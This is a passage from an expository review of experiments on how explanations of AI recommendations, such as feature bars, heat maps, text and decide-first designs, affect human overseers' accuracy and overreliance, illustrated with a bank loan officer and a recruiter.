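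Barach tested the method on census data, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the people the model had harmed, while choosing decisions by group membership found 6%. Barach counts people as harmed if the same test changes their decision, which makes the result less impressive. The method also misses any proxy that nobody has listed.

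### What the recruiter and the auditor need

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision from people who review a system's overall performance. A recruiter usually approves each decision, but whoever reviews overall performance needs access to all the applications, including those that never reached the shortlist.

| Option | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who should use it |
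|---|---|---|---|
| Show protected features and their influence | Direct use of sex or race | Proxies | Auditor |
| Hide protected features | Nothing, but it limits the reviewer's own bias | Bias in the classifier | Case reviewer |
| Show selection and error rates by group | A pattern across many decisions | Which decisions were wrong | Auditor |
| Re-score as a matched person | Whether the listed features changed this decision | Unlisted proxies | Auditor, who can send flagged cases to a reviewer |

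The auditor needs error rates as well as selection rates. Suppose another classifier shortlists all 40 qualified women and all 60 qualified men from groups of 100. The selection ratio is again 67%, but this classifier rejects no qualified applicants. Error rates are harder to obtain because rejected applicants, like people refused loans, leave no outcome to check. The auditor may also lack information about the classifier itself. Punzi and colleagues warn that a company that builds recruitment software on another firm's language model may not get the technical details it needs, which also makes oversight harder for the employer.

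If the hypothetical employer's auditor finds that career breaks are irrelevant to job performance, the employer should remove them from the classifier. The classifier would then shortlist all 60 qualified women and all 60 qualified men. Until then, the employer can tell recruiters to disregard career breaks and give them the files of everyone the classifier rejected because of one. The recruiters can correct those decisions without knowing any applicant's sex.

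## In what form and at what moment should an explanation be shown?

A loan officer can see the same feature influences as coloured bars, a shaded table or a paragraph, either before or after forming a view of the case. The form and timing affect how people interpret an explanation, how long they look at it, and how often it changes their minds.

### Bars with and without a direction

The applicant in the earlier example has a score of 0.31, which is 0.07 above average. Missed payments add 0.12, debts add 0.05, and a long relationship with the bank subtracts 0.10. In a chart of signed influences, the bars for missed payments and debts point one way and the bar for the long relationship points the other. An unsigned chart shows only how much each feature mattered. Some unsigned charts include all three features, so the officer can't see that the long relationship helped the applicant. Others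 include only the features that support the recommendation.

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared signed bars with unsigned bars of this last kind. In the study, 335 participants predicted a classifier's output from five features of a wine, a patch of forest or a person. They practised with feedback and then predicted new cases. The table shows how often they were right. The groups that had bars could see them while making these predictions.

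| Classifier's task | No bars | Unsigned bars | Signed bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| Forest type | 58.0% | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Wine quality | 61.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% |

Signed bars were significantly better than no bars in all three tasks, and better than unsigned bars in the forest and wine tasks. Unsigned bars were significantly better than no bars only in the income task.

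An earlier study, in which 20 students thought aloud, suggests why. With signed bars, all the students added up the bars on each side and chose the side with the larger total. With unsigned bars, some guessed from experience which way each feature pushed before adding up the bars. Others looked at the features with the longest bars and recalled cases with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the bar lengths alone, which is a mistake because the same length can go with very different values. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues matched these strategies to the 335 participants' answers, 22% to 35% of the sessions with unsigned bars best fitted a strategy that ignored the bars.

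Participants could score high with signed bars by summing them to work out the output, without understanding anything about wine. A loan officer, by contrast, already sees the recommendation and has to judge whether it is right. The experiment therefore shows that people read signed bars as intended, but not that the bars help them catch errors. Participants also learned little that lasted. After the bars were removed, only one of six comparisons showed a significant advantage for people who had practised with them over people who had never seen them.

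The researchers left numbers off the bars to avoid overloading people, so the study can't show whether "+0.12" beside a bar would help.

### Charts, words and highlighted passages

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants read a table of facts about each student and made a first prediction. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of 15 cases, and made a final prediction. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw feature influences in one of three forms. The last column covers cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first prediction.

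| Form | Time spent on the final choice, relative to no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, relative to no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green shading in the table | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

Text persuaded people to accept the AI's answer but did not always help them judge whether it was right. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read text switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of the cases where this corrected a mistake and in 73.3% of the cases where it introduced one. Participants with AI experience were better at telling these cases apart, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of them respectively. These subgroup figures are only descriptive. The comparison of forms is also imperfect, because the researchers tested text and bar charts in a second round, with a different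 AI and a different way of calculating the influences.

Highlighting within a document affects what people read. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, asked 30 people to judge whether medical abstracts belonged to the topic a classifier had assigned. Participants were right 63.1% of the time when they saw highlighted sentences and a bar showing the classifier's confidence, and 60.0% of the time without these aids, a difference that was not significant. With the aids, they took about 15 seconds longer per abstract and felt much more confident.

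In interviews, 16 participants said the highlights had influenced their reading. Some read the highlighted sentences first or spent more time on them, and some read only those. A loan officer who read only the highlighted sentences would miss the former bank's letter, which the classifier never received.

Another problem was that the confidence bar ran from 0% to 100%, although the classifier assigned a topic only when its confidence was above 50%. A half-full bar therefore meant maximum uncertainty, but three participants may have read such values as "somewhat confident". A loan officer could similarly mistake a 31% default risk for a low one, so the bank should mark its 20% limit on the risk scale.

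For images, a designer can highlight influential regions or show similar examples. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared the two with 274 people, who identified birds in 12 photographs. Participants first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI's, which were right for seven of the photographs. The examples were the two training photographs most similar to the one being identified, according to the AI's internal calculations. A combined display highlighted the influential regions on those examples.

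| Shown with the AI's answer | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted regions | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Highlighted examples | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

None of the explanations improved on the AI's answer alone. People who saw examples tended to follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. If they engaged more with the examples, this did not make them better at checking the answer.

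Similar examples worked better in the small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, but those examples included the true answers. Casolin and colleagues showed photographs without labels, so a similar-looking bird could reassure people without proving anything. Chen and colleagues' participants were also thinking aloud, which may have made them consider the examples more carefully.

### When is checking worth the effort?

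Spillner and colleagues found that 87% of participants missed an instruction, hidden in one explanation, to choose the wrong answer. They had included it to identify careless participants, assuming that people would read the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Their quick decisions were no less accurate than their slow ones, so they had not simply clicked through the study.

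In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice. Across the study, participants took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spending less time after agreement is sensible up to a point. Participants' first choices were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in 84% of cases where they agreed and only 59% where they disagreed. Checking would therefore be more useful after a disagreement.

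But errors are often not independent. The missed payments could mislead both the loan officer and the classifier. The two would then agree on refusal, so the officer would skim the explanation and not read the letter.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not necessarily consciously. In a simplified version of this account, the AI is right with probability *p*, a check finds and fixes an error with probability *s*, and an uncorrected error costs the overseer *B*. Checking is worth its cost *c* if

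(1 − p) × s × B > c.

Suppose the loan classifier is right 80% of the time, a check fixes half of its errors, and each uncorrected error later gives the officer an hour of extra work. A check then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes of later work. Checking saves the officer time overall if they can open the relevant page from the display and read it in two minutes, but not if they have to search the file for ten. The bank loses much more from a bad loan than the value of an hour's work, so it may want checks even when they take the officer more time than they save.

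Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to pick the correct exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its proposed path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the proposed path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where following a line takes much less effort than finding the way out, but not in small or medium ones. In the next experiment, people read a description of the path in words ("left, up, right"). This was harder to check, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation.

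In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer. However, software that can colour an error has already detected it, so it could withhold the answer instead.

The researchers also varied the reward, and among 114 people, overreliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so checking it perfectly was worth about 12 cents per maze with the high reward and a quarter of a cent with the low one.

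A loan officer cannot check a 31% risk estimate the way a participant could check a path, so *s* is close to zero and the officer has little reason to study the score for long.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Instead of making checks easier, a designer can make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call measures of this kind cognitive forcing functions, and tested three of them:

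- Deciding first: participants made a decision alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer.
- Waiting: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- Asking: the suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the recognised ingredients and compared possible replacements. The table covers the choice of ingredient to remove and combines the results for the three forcing measures, which did not differ significantly.

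| | No AI | Explained suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people corrected the AI's errors, although people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72% without forcing.

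People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so officers' preferences are a poor guide to choosing a design. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions, including the replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

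Deciding first did not help in a randomised experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told all of them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The AI's recommendations were then right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

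Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording, while the other half listened and decided alone, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Across both groups, final accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first ten recordings to 58.3% on the last ten. Among those who decided first, the accuracy of unaided answers did not fall significantly, so the AI's recommendations were leading them to abandon correct answers.

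The AI's recommendations were all wrong on the last ten recordings, so accuracy there equals the error recovery rate. Participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw it first. The effect of timing differed significantly across the four blocks of recordings, but a rough calculation from the published averages gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference in the last block alone. The study is therefore only weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it suggests that a large benefit is unlikely under these conditions.

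Afterwards, only six participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline. Those who decided first became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the claim of 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

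Several differences could explain why forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds:

- The meal explanations gave people something to examine. Someone who saw rice in the photograph could notice that it was missing from the AI's list. The physicians saw only "normal" or "abnormal", with no reasons.
- Most people can recognise rice, but a heart murmur can be hard to hear. The physicians rated their own listening skills at 3 out of 5 on average, so many may have had little confidence in their first answer.
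- The physicians who saw the AI's answer first still listened to each recording before deciding. In the meal study, people who saw the suggestion at once could accept it without examining the photograph, so forcing had more room to help.
- The meal AI made errors at a constant rate, while the heart-sound AI started well and then failed completely.

Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear which mattered. Forcing also failed in a study of 373 people cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), where three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

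Deciding first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed.

### Which design choices have experimental support?

Experiments support using signed bars, which show whether each feature raised or lowered the score, over unsigned ones. They also support making errors easy to see in explanations and rewarding people for correct decisions, although the evidence for both comes mainly from maze tasks. Paragraphs of text hold people's attention longer than shaded tables, but they can persuade people to accept wrong recommendations. The evidence is mixed on whether people should make their own decision first.

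Some common advice goes further than these results support. The editorial *Artificial intelligence in human physiology* recommends that physicians interpret a test before seeing the AI's interpretation. This is plausible, but it did not help with the heart sounds. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" as best practice against automation bias. A dashboard could contain any of the displays described above, including those that made people follow wrong advice more often.

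There may be other reasons to have people decide first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve diagnostic skills, though they did not test this. It would also give a bank a record of its officers' unaided decisions, which the bank needs to find out what information they lack. The bank could ask officers to decide first on only a random sample of files, to avoid slowing down every case.

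## Do explanations help people decide correctly?

Suppose the bank's officers decide 70% of a set of old applications correctly on their own, 79% when they see the classifier's recommendation, and 80% when they see the recommendation with an explanation. An experiment that compared only unaided decisions with decisions made using both the recommendation and the explanation would show a gain of ten points, but nine of those come from the recommendation. If the classifier alone gets 80% right, the bank could have reached the same accuracy by accepting every recommendation.

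To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to compare people who see it with people who see only the recommendation, and both groups with the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues made these comparisons in an influential 2021 study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help than people or the AI did alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. They only made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Daish and colleagues note that in many other experiments, people with AI did worse than the AI alone. They also warn that judging such teams only by accuracy could encourage unfair decisions.

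### Results across many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Researchers often put those results on one scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation of officers' accuracy is 10 percentage points, g = 0.2 means a difference of two points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

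*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), but beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46).

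Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If people's errors on the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, the AI would have been right in 69% of disagreements, so participants who kept their own answer would usually have been wrong.

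Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, according to the supplement by Vaccaro and colleagues. The average effect of combining them, compared with whichever did better alone, was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without; negative values mean the combination did worse. This evidence is indirect, because the two groups of experiments may also differ in their tasks and participants.

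Haag (2026) made the comparison directly in a newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" means explainable AI). It combined 33 studies of classification tasks. Haag excluded studies in which people only had to predict the AI's output and studies in which the same people used several displays, since practice with one display could affect their results with the next.

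| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Recommendation with explanation, against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Recommendation with explanation, against recommendation alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

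The last row is based on 7,706 participants. If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise it by less than one point. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with an explanation would outscore a random person without one about 52.5% of the time.

Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups or left many participants out of the analysis. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, and the low-risk average is not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

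The type of explanation did not matter significantly either. The average effect was 0.11 for feature influences, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Results varied moderately between studies, but most of this variation came from five results in which explanations did much more good or harm than usual. Without them, the studies were fairly consistent and showed a very small average benefit of 0.10.

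### Can people learn to use explanations?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that such averages are low because participants had little chance to learn. It re-examines the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study was a single session with 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback.

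With explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), although the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

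This is plausible, because someone who sees a highlighted feature and then the right answer can learn when that feature misleads the AI. But only 24 results combine explanations with feedback, and none of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback. Researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen easier tasks. Marusich and colleagues gave participants the right answer after every case, and their explanations still did not improve accuracy.

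The accuracy people gain from an AI's help may also disappear when they work without it. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), 1,200 people identified biological species in images. They were more accurate with the AI, but explanations led them to copy its predictions more often, including the wrong ones. After working with the AI, they were not significantly better at the task on their own.

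### Factory workers and radiologists

Two experiments with professionals found larger benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) first tested workers at a Siemens factory, who each had 35 minutes to check 200 images of electronic products for faults such as missing components. An AI gave each product a quality score from 0 to 100. The experiment compared showing the score alone with also showing a heat map of where the AI suspected a fault. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, again with a score alone or with a heat map as well.

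| | Workers, score alone | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score alone | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faults or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy again averages the accuracy on the two kinds of image. The AI alone scored 95.6% in the factory experiment and 82.2% in the X-ray experiment. In both, the groups with heat maps did slightly better than the AI on average, while the groups without them did worse.

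In the factory, the heat maps helped workers both accept right predictions and catch wrong ones, which is what designers hope for. Workers took about five seconds per product with or without the maps. The paper reports a fivefold fall in the median error rate. The average error rate fell by less, from 11.4% to 3.7%.

The workers could easily check the AI by comparing the highlighted spot with the same spot in a picture of a faultless product, which was always on the screen. Fok and Weld's maze example is similar, because following a proposed path takes less effort than solving the maze. However, the study did not test whether easy checking explains its results, and the factory AI was also much more accurate than the X-ray AI.

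The radiologists did better with heat maps only because they accepted more correct predictions. They found as many lesions with heat maps as without, so the improvement must have come from X-rays without lesions. We can infer from the figures that they judged about 77% of these correctly with heat maps, compared with 68% without. But they also overruled fewer wrong predictions, which made them a weaker safeguard against the AI's errors.

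Both experiments show that heat maps improved on the score alone. Neither had a group without AI, so they cannot show whether the score itself helped.

### Brain scans and other medical studies

A randomised trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 did include unaided readings. In it, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with a plain AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

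*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct advice with annotations made the odds of a correct diagnosis 1.84 times as high as without AI. If unaided readers were right 70% of the time, this would raise their accuracy to about 81%. But the figure covers only cases where the AI was right, and it combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it does not show how much the annotations added to a plain prediction. Participants rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than plain advice.

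The trial also found that rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than accepting wrong advice. This may partly reflect how often each mistake was possible. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a doctor who rejects 10% of its correct predictions makes eight mistakes, while one who accepts 35% of its wrong predictions makes seven. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to describe the same experiment, also studied how participants used the advice, through eye-tracking and by asking some of them to think aloud.

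Other medical studies have found mixed effects from explanations. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. People also relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own view. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

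A second review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, looks more favourable, with better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. However, some of these improvements are relative to doctors working without AI. For example, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when they used an AI that also highlighted the regions that influenced its prediction. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the highlighting from the effect of the prediction itself.

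Some evidence also suggests that explanations change how people examine an image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports an experiment with chest X-rays. When the AI was wrong, participants looked back and forth between its output and the X-ray more often, especially if they had an explanation they could check against the image. They also rejected wrong advice somewhat more often, but the researchers do not treat this difference as evidence of better decisions.

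### Loans and job applications

The study most relevant to the loan officer is *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which compares two kinds of explanation. It analysed the decisions of 146 people who judged loan applications and 96 who screened job candidates. All of them saw an AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a local explanation, which showed how each feature influenced the prediction in that one case. Others saw a "model-centric" explanation, such as a rule that the AI appeared to follow.

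The table shows how often people made the right decision when the AI was right, calculated from the paper's statistical model.

| AI's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

Local explanations helped people accept correct predictions, but the AI's stated confidence mattered more. This gives the bank another reason to check confidence figures before displaying them.

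The results are much less certain for cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Local explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people who do not enjoy demanding thinking and increase it among those who do, but this finding rests on only 133 decisions. The percentages are also hard to trust, because the overreliance rates reported in the text are between 11% and 28%, while the coefficients for the hiring task imply rates between 62% and 81%.

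This analysis did not include anyone who saw the recommendation without an explanation, so local explanations may have been better than model-centric ones but not better than having no explanation. Cau and Spano, summarizing the original loan study, report that feature influences did not significantly improve performance.

### Understanding, trust and accuracy

Many researchers measure something easier than the quality of decisions, such as whether people can describe the model or whether they trust it. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether better descriptions go along with better choices. People with experience in machine learning saw saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that influenced a model. In one task, they judged which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. One model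 had learned to detect trains and buses, while the other had learned from wrong labels and detected cars. In another task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output.

Neither of two standard kinds of saliency map improved accuracy significantly. The researchers also made artificial "oracle" maps that followed simple rules and made the answer almost obvious. These did not help significantly either, although accuracy in the first task was 75.6% with them and 67.8% without any maps.

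The oracle maps did seem to improve people's descriptions in the first task. Of the people who saw them, 41.7% mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with standard maps. But in the second task, 83.3% of people without maps noticed the most important pattern, compared with 33.3% with oracle maps and 12.5% with standard maps. Some people with standard maps instead proposed complicated theories, such as that the model failed for vehicles seen at certain angles.

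The percentages suggest that each group had only six people, so 16.7% means one person. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. The result is still a reason not to assume that an accurate description of a model will lead to good decisions about particular images.

Trust is an even weaker substitute for accuracy. In the imaging review, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. More trust improves decisions only if people follow the AI more mainly when it is right. The other medical review describes two studies in which explanations reduced trust when the AI gave wrong advice, and rightly calls this desirable. An average trust rating doesn't show whether trust changed when the AI was right or when it was wrong.

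### Why the results disagree

How accurate people are relative to the AI matters more than their expertise. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI to the better of the two alone, and found practically the same average effect for experts and non-experts (−0.23). Factory workers and radiologists know more about their work than online participants do, but a radiologist may still be less accurate than the software at a narrow task.

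Studies that show people explanations may also be testing very different things, because the quality of the explanations differs. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about videos with an AI's help. The AI's answers helped significantly only if they came with accurate explanations, and people did worse with inaccurate explanations than with none.

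Another reason is that experimenters choose how often the AI is wrong. With heat maps, the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study followed 9.7 percentage points more of the right predictions and overruled 6.9 points fewer of the wrong ones. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, people's accuracy changes by 9.7p − 6.9(1 − p) points. The table shows this change at three levels of AI accuracy, both for the heat maps and for a hypothetical display that raises the error recovery rate by 9.7 points and lowers the agreement rate by 6.9.

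| AI's accuracy | Display that encourages agreement | Display that encourages scepticism |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.4 points | +1.4 points |
| 80% | +6.4 points | −3.6 points |
| 95% | +8.9 points | −6.1 points |

Many experimenters make the AI wrong about half the time so that they can observe enough errors. This makes displays that encourage scepticism look better than they would in a bank whose classifier is right 80% of the time. This comparison assumes that people react to each recommendation the same way however accurate the AI is, which is unlikely if they notice how often it fails.

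Some tasks also leave little for an explanation to reveal. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that, in some experiments, even an ideal decision-maker could not have identified the right answers from the information on the screen. By contrast, in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen (2026) deliberately gave a model systematic errors that people could recognise and correct. The 42 participants significantly outperformed the model, whether they could discuss the explanations with a chatbot or had a question-and-answer format. The study had no group without explanations, but it shows that people can improve on a model if its errors are visible.

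Finally, small studies produce erratic results. With 20 people per group, as in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if g is about 0.9 or more. They would need about 1,900 people per group to have the same chance of detecting Haag's average of 0.09. A small study that finds a significant benefit will therefore usually overstate it.

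### How a bank could test its display

To test whether its explanations work, a bank could randomly assign officers to three groups that decide old applications without the classifier, with its recommendation, or with the recommendation and an explanation. A fourth group could see highlights on randomly chosen features. If that group did as well as the one with real explanations, any benefit would not be due to the explanations' content. The bank should use the usual mix of right and wrong recommendations, or adjust the results to that mix, and report separately how often officers agree with the classifier and how often they correct its errors.

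An evaluation of explanations also needs an estimate of how well anyone could decide using the information in the files. For example, the classifier might be right about 80 of 100 test files, and a careful reader might find a document in some of them that contradicts one of the classifier's inputs.

| Contradicting document? | Files | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
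| No | 75 | 69 | 6 | Accept |
| Yes | 25 | 11 | 14 | Override |

An officer who always chose the best response would get 69 + 14 = 83 files right, while still accepting six wrong recommendations and overriding eleven right ones. If real officers got 79 right with the recommendation alone and 81 with the explanation, the explanation would have closed half the gap to 83. Measured against a perfect score of 100, the same improvement would close only about a tenth of the gap.

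If the files contained no useful evidence besides the recommendations, the ideal officer would accept them all, and the best possible result would be 80. No display could improve on that result without adding information, though an analyst might call the officer's behavior overreliance.

The bank should estimate the best response from one set of files and count the correct decisions on another. Otherwise, it will find patterns that exist only by chance, especially if it divides the files into many small groups. The result is only a lower bound if officers notice evidence that the analysts did not record.

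A related calculation, which measures how much complementary information the AI provides, can help the bank decide whether a test is worth running. Guo and colleagues analysed four tasks in which people stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The more complementary information the AI provided, the more people's judgments improved. If a recommendation provides almost none, the bank should look for better information before redesigning the display.

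One session cannot show how officers will use the display after a year. Some may stop reading explanations that rarely change their decision, while others may learn which ones to question. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects. The bank could measure these for explanations by comparing officers with different histories of using them. The figures below are hypothetical.

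| Display in the first 11 months | Display in month 12 | Correct decisions in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | Recommendation alone | 80% |
| Recommendation alone | With explanation | 84% |
| With explanation | With explanation | 81% |
| With explanation | Recommendation alone | 78% |

Officers who see explanations for the first time do four points better than those who have never seen them (the immediate effect). Long use removes three of these points (the habituation effect), leaving an overall benefit of one point (the global effect). Officers who lose the explanations after 11 months do two points worse than those who never had them. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect, and here it suggests that officers have come to depend on the explanations.

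A bank might instead show each officer explanations on a random half of their files. That would be simpler, but seeing explanations on some files could affect how officers handle the others. If they reacted like the officers in the last two rows, the bank would compare 81% with 78% and conclude that explanations add three points, when introducing them would add only one.

Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects with a trial in which some people always have assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Such a trial needs many participants. A bank with 40 officers could detect a very large fall in the error recovery rate, but not a benefit of one point. To detect smaller differences, it would have to combine its results with those of other banks that use the same display.
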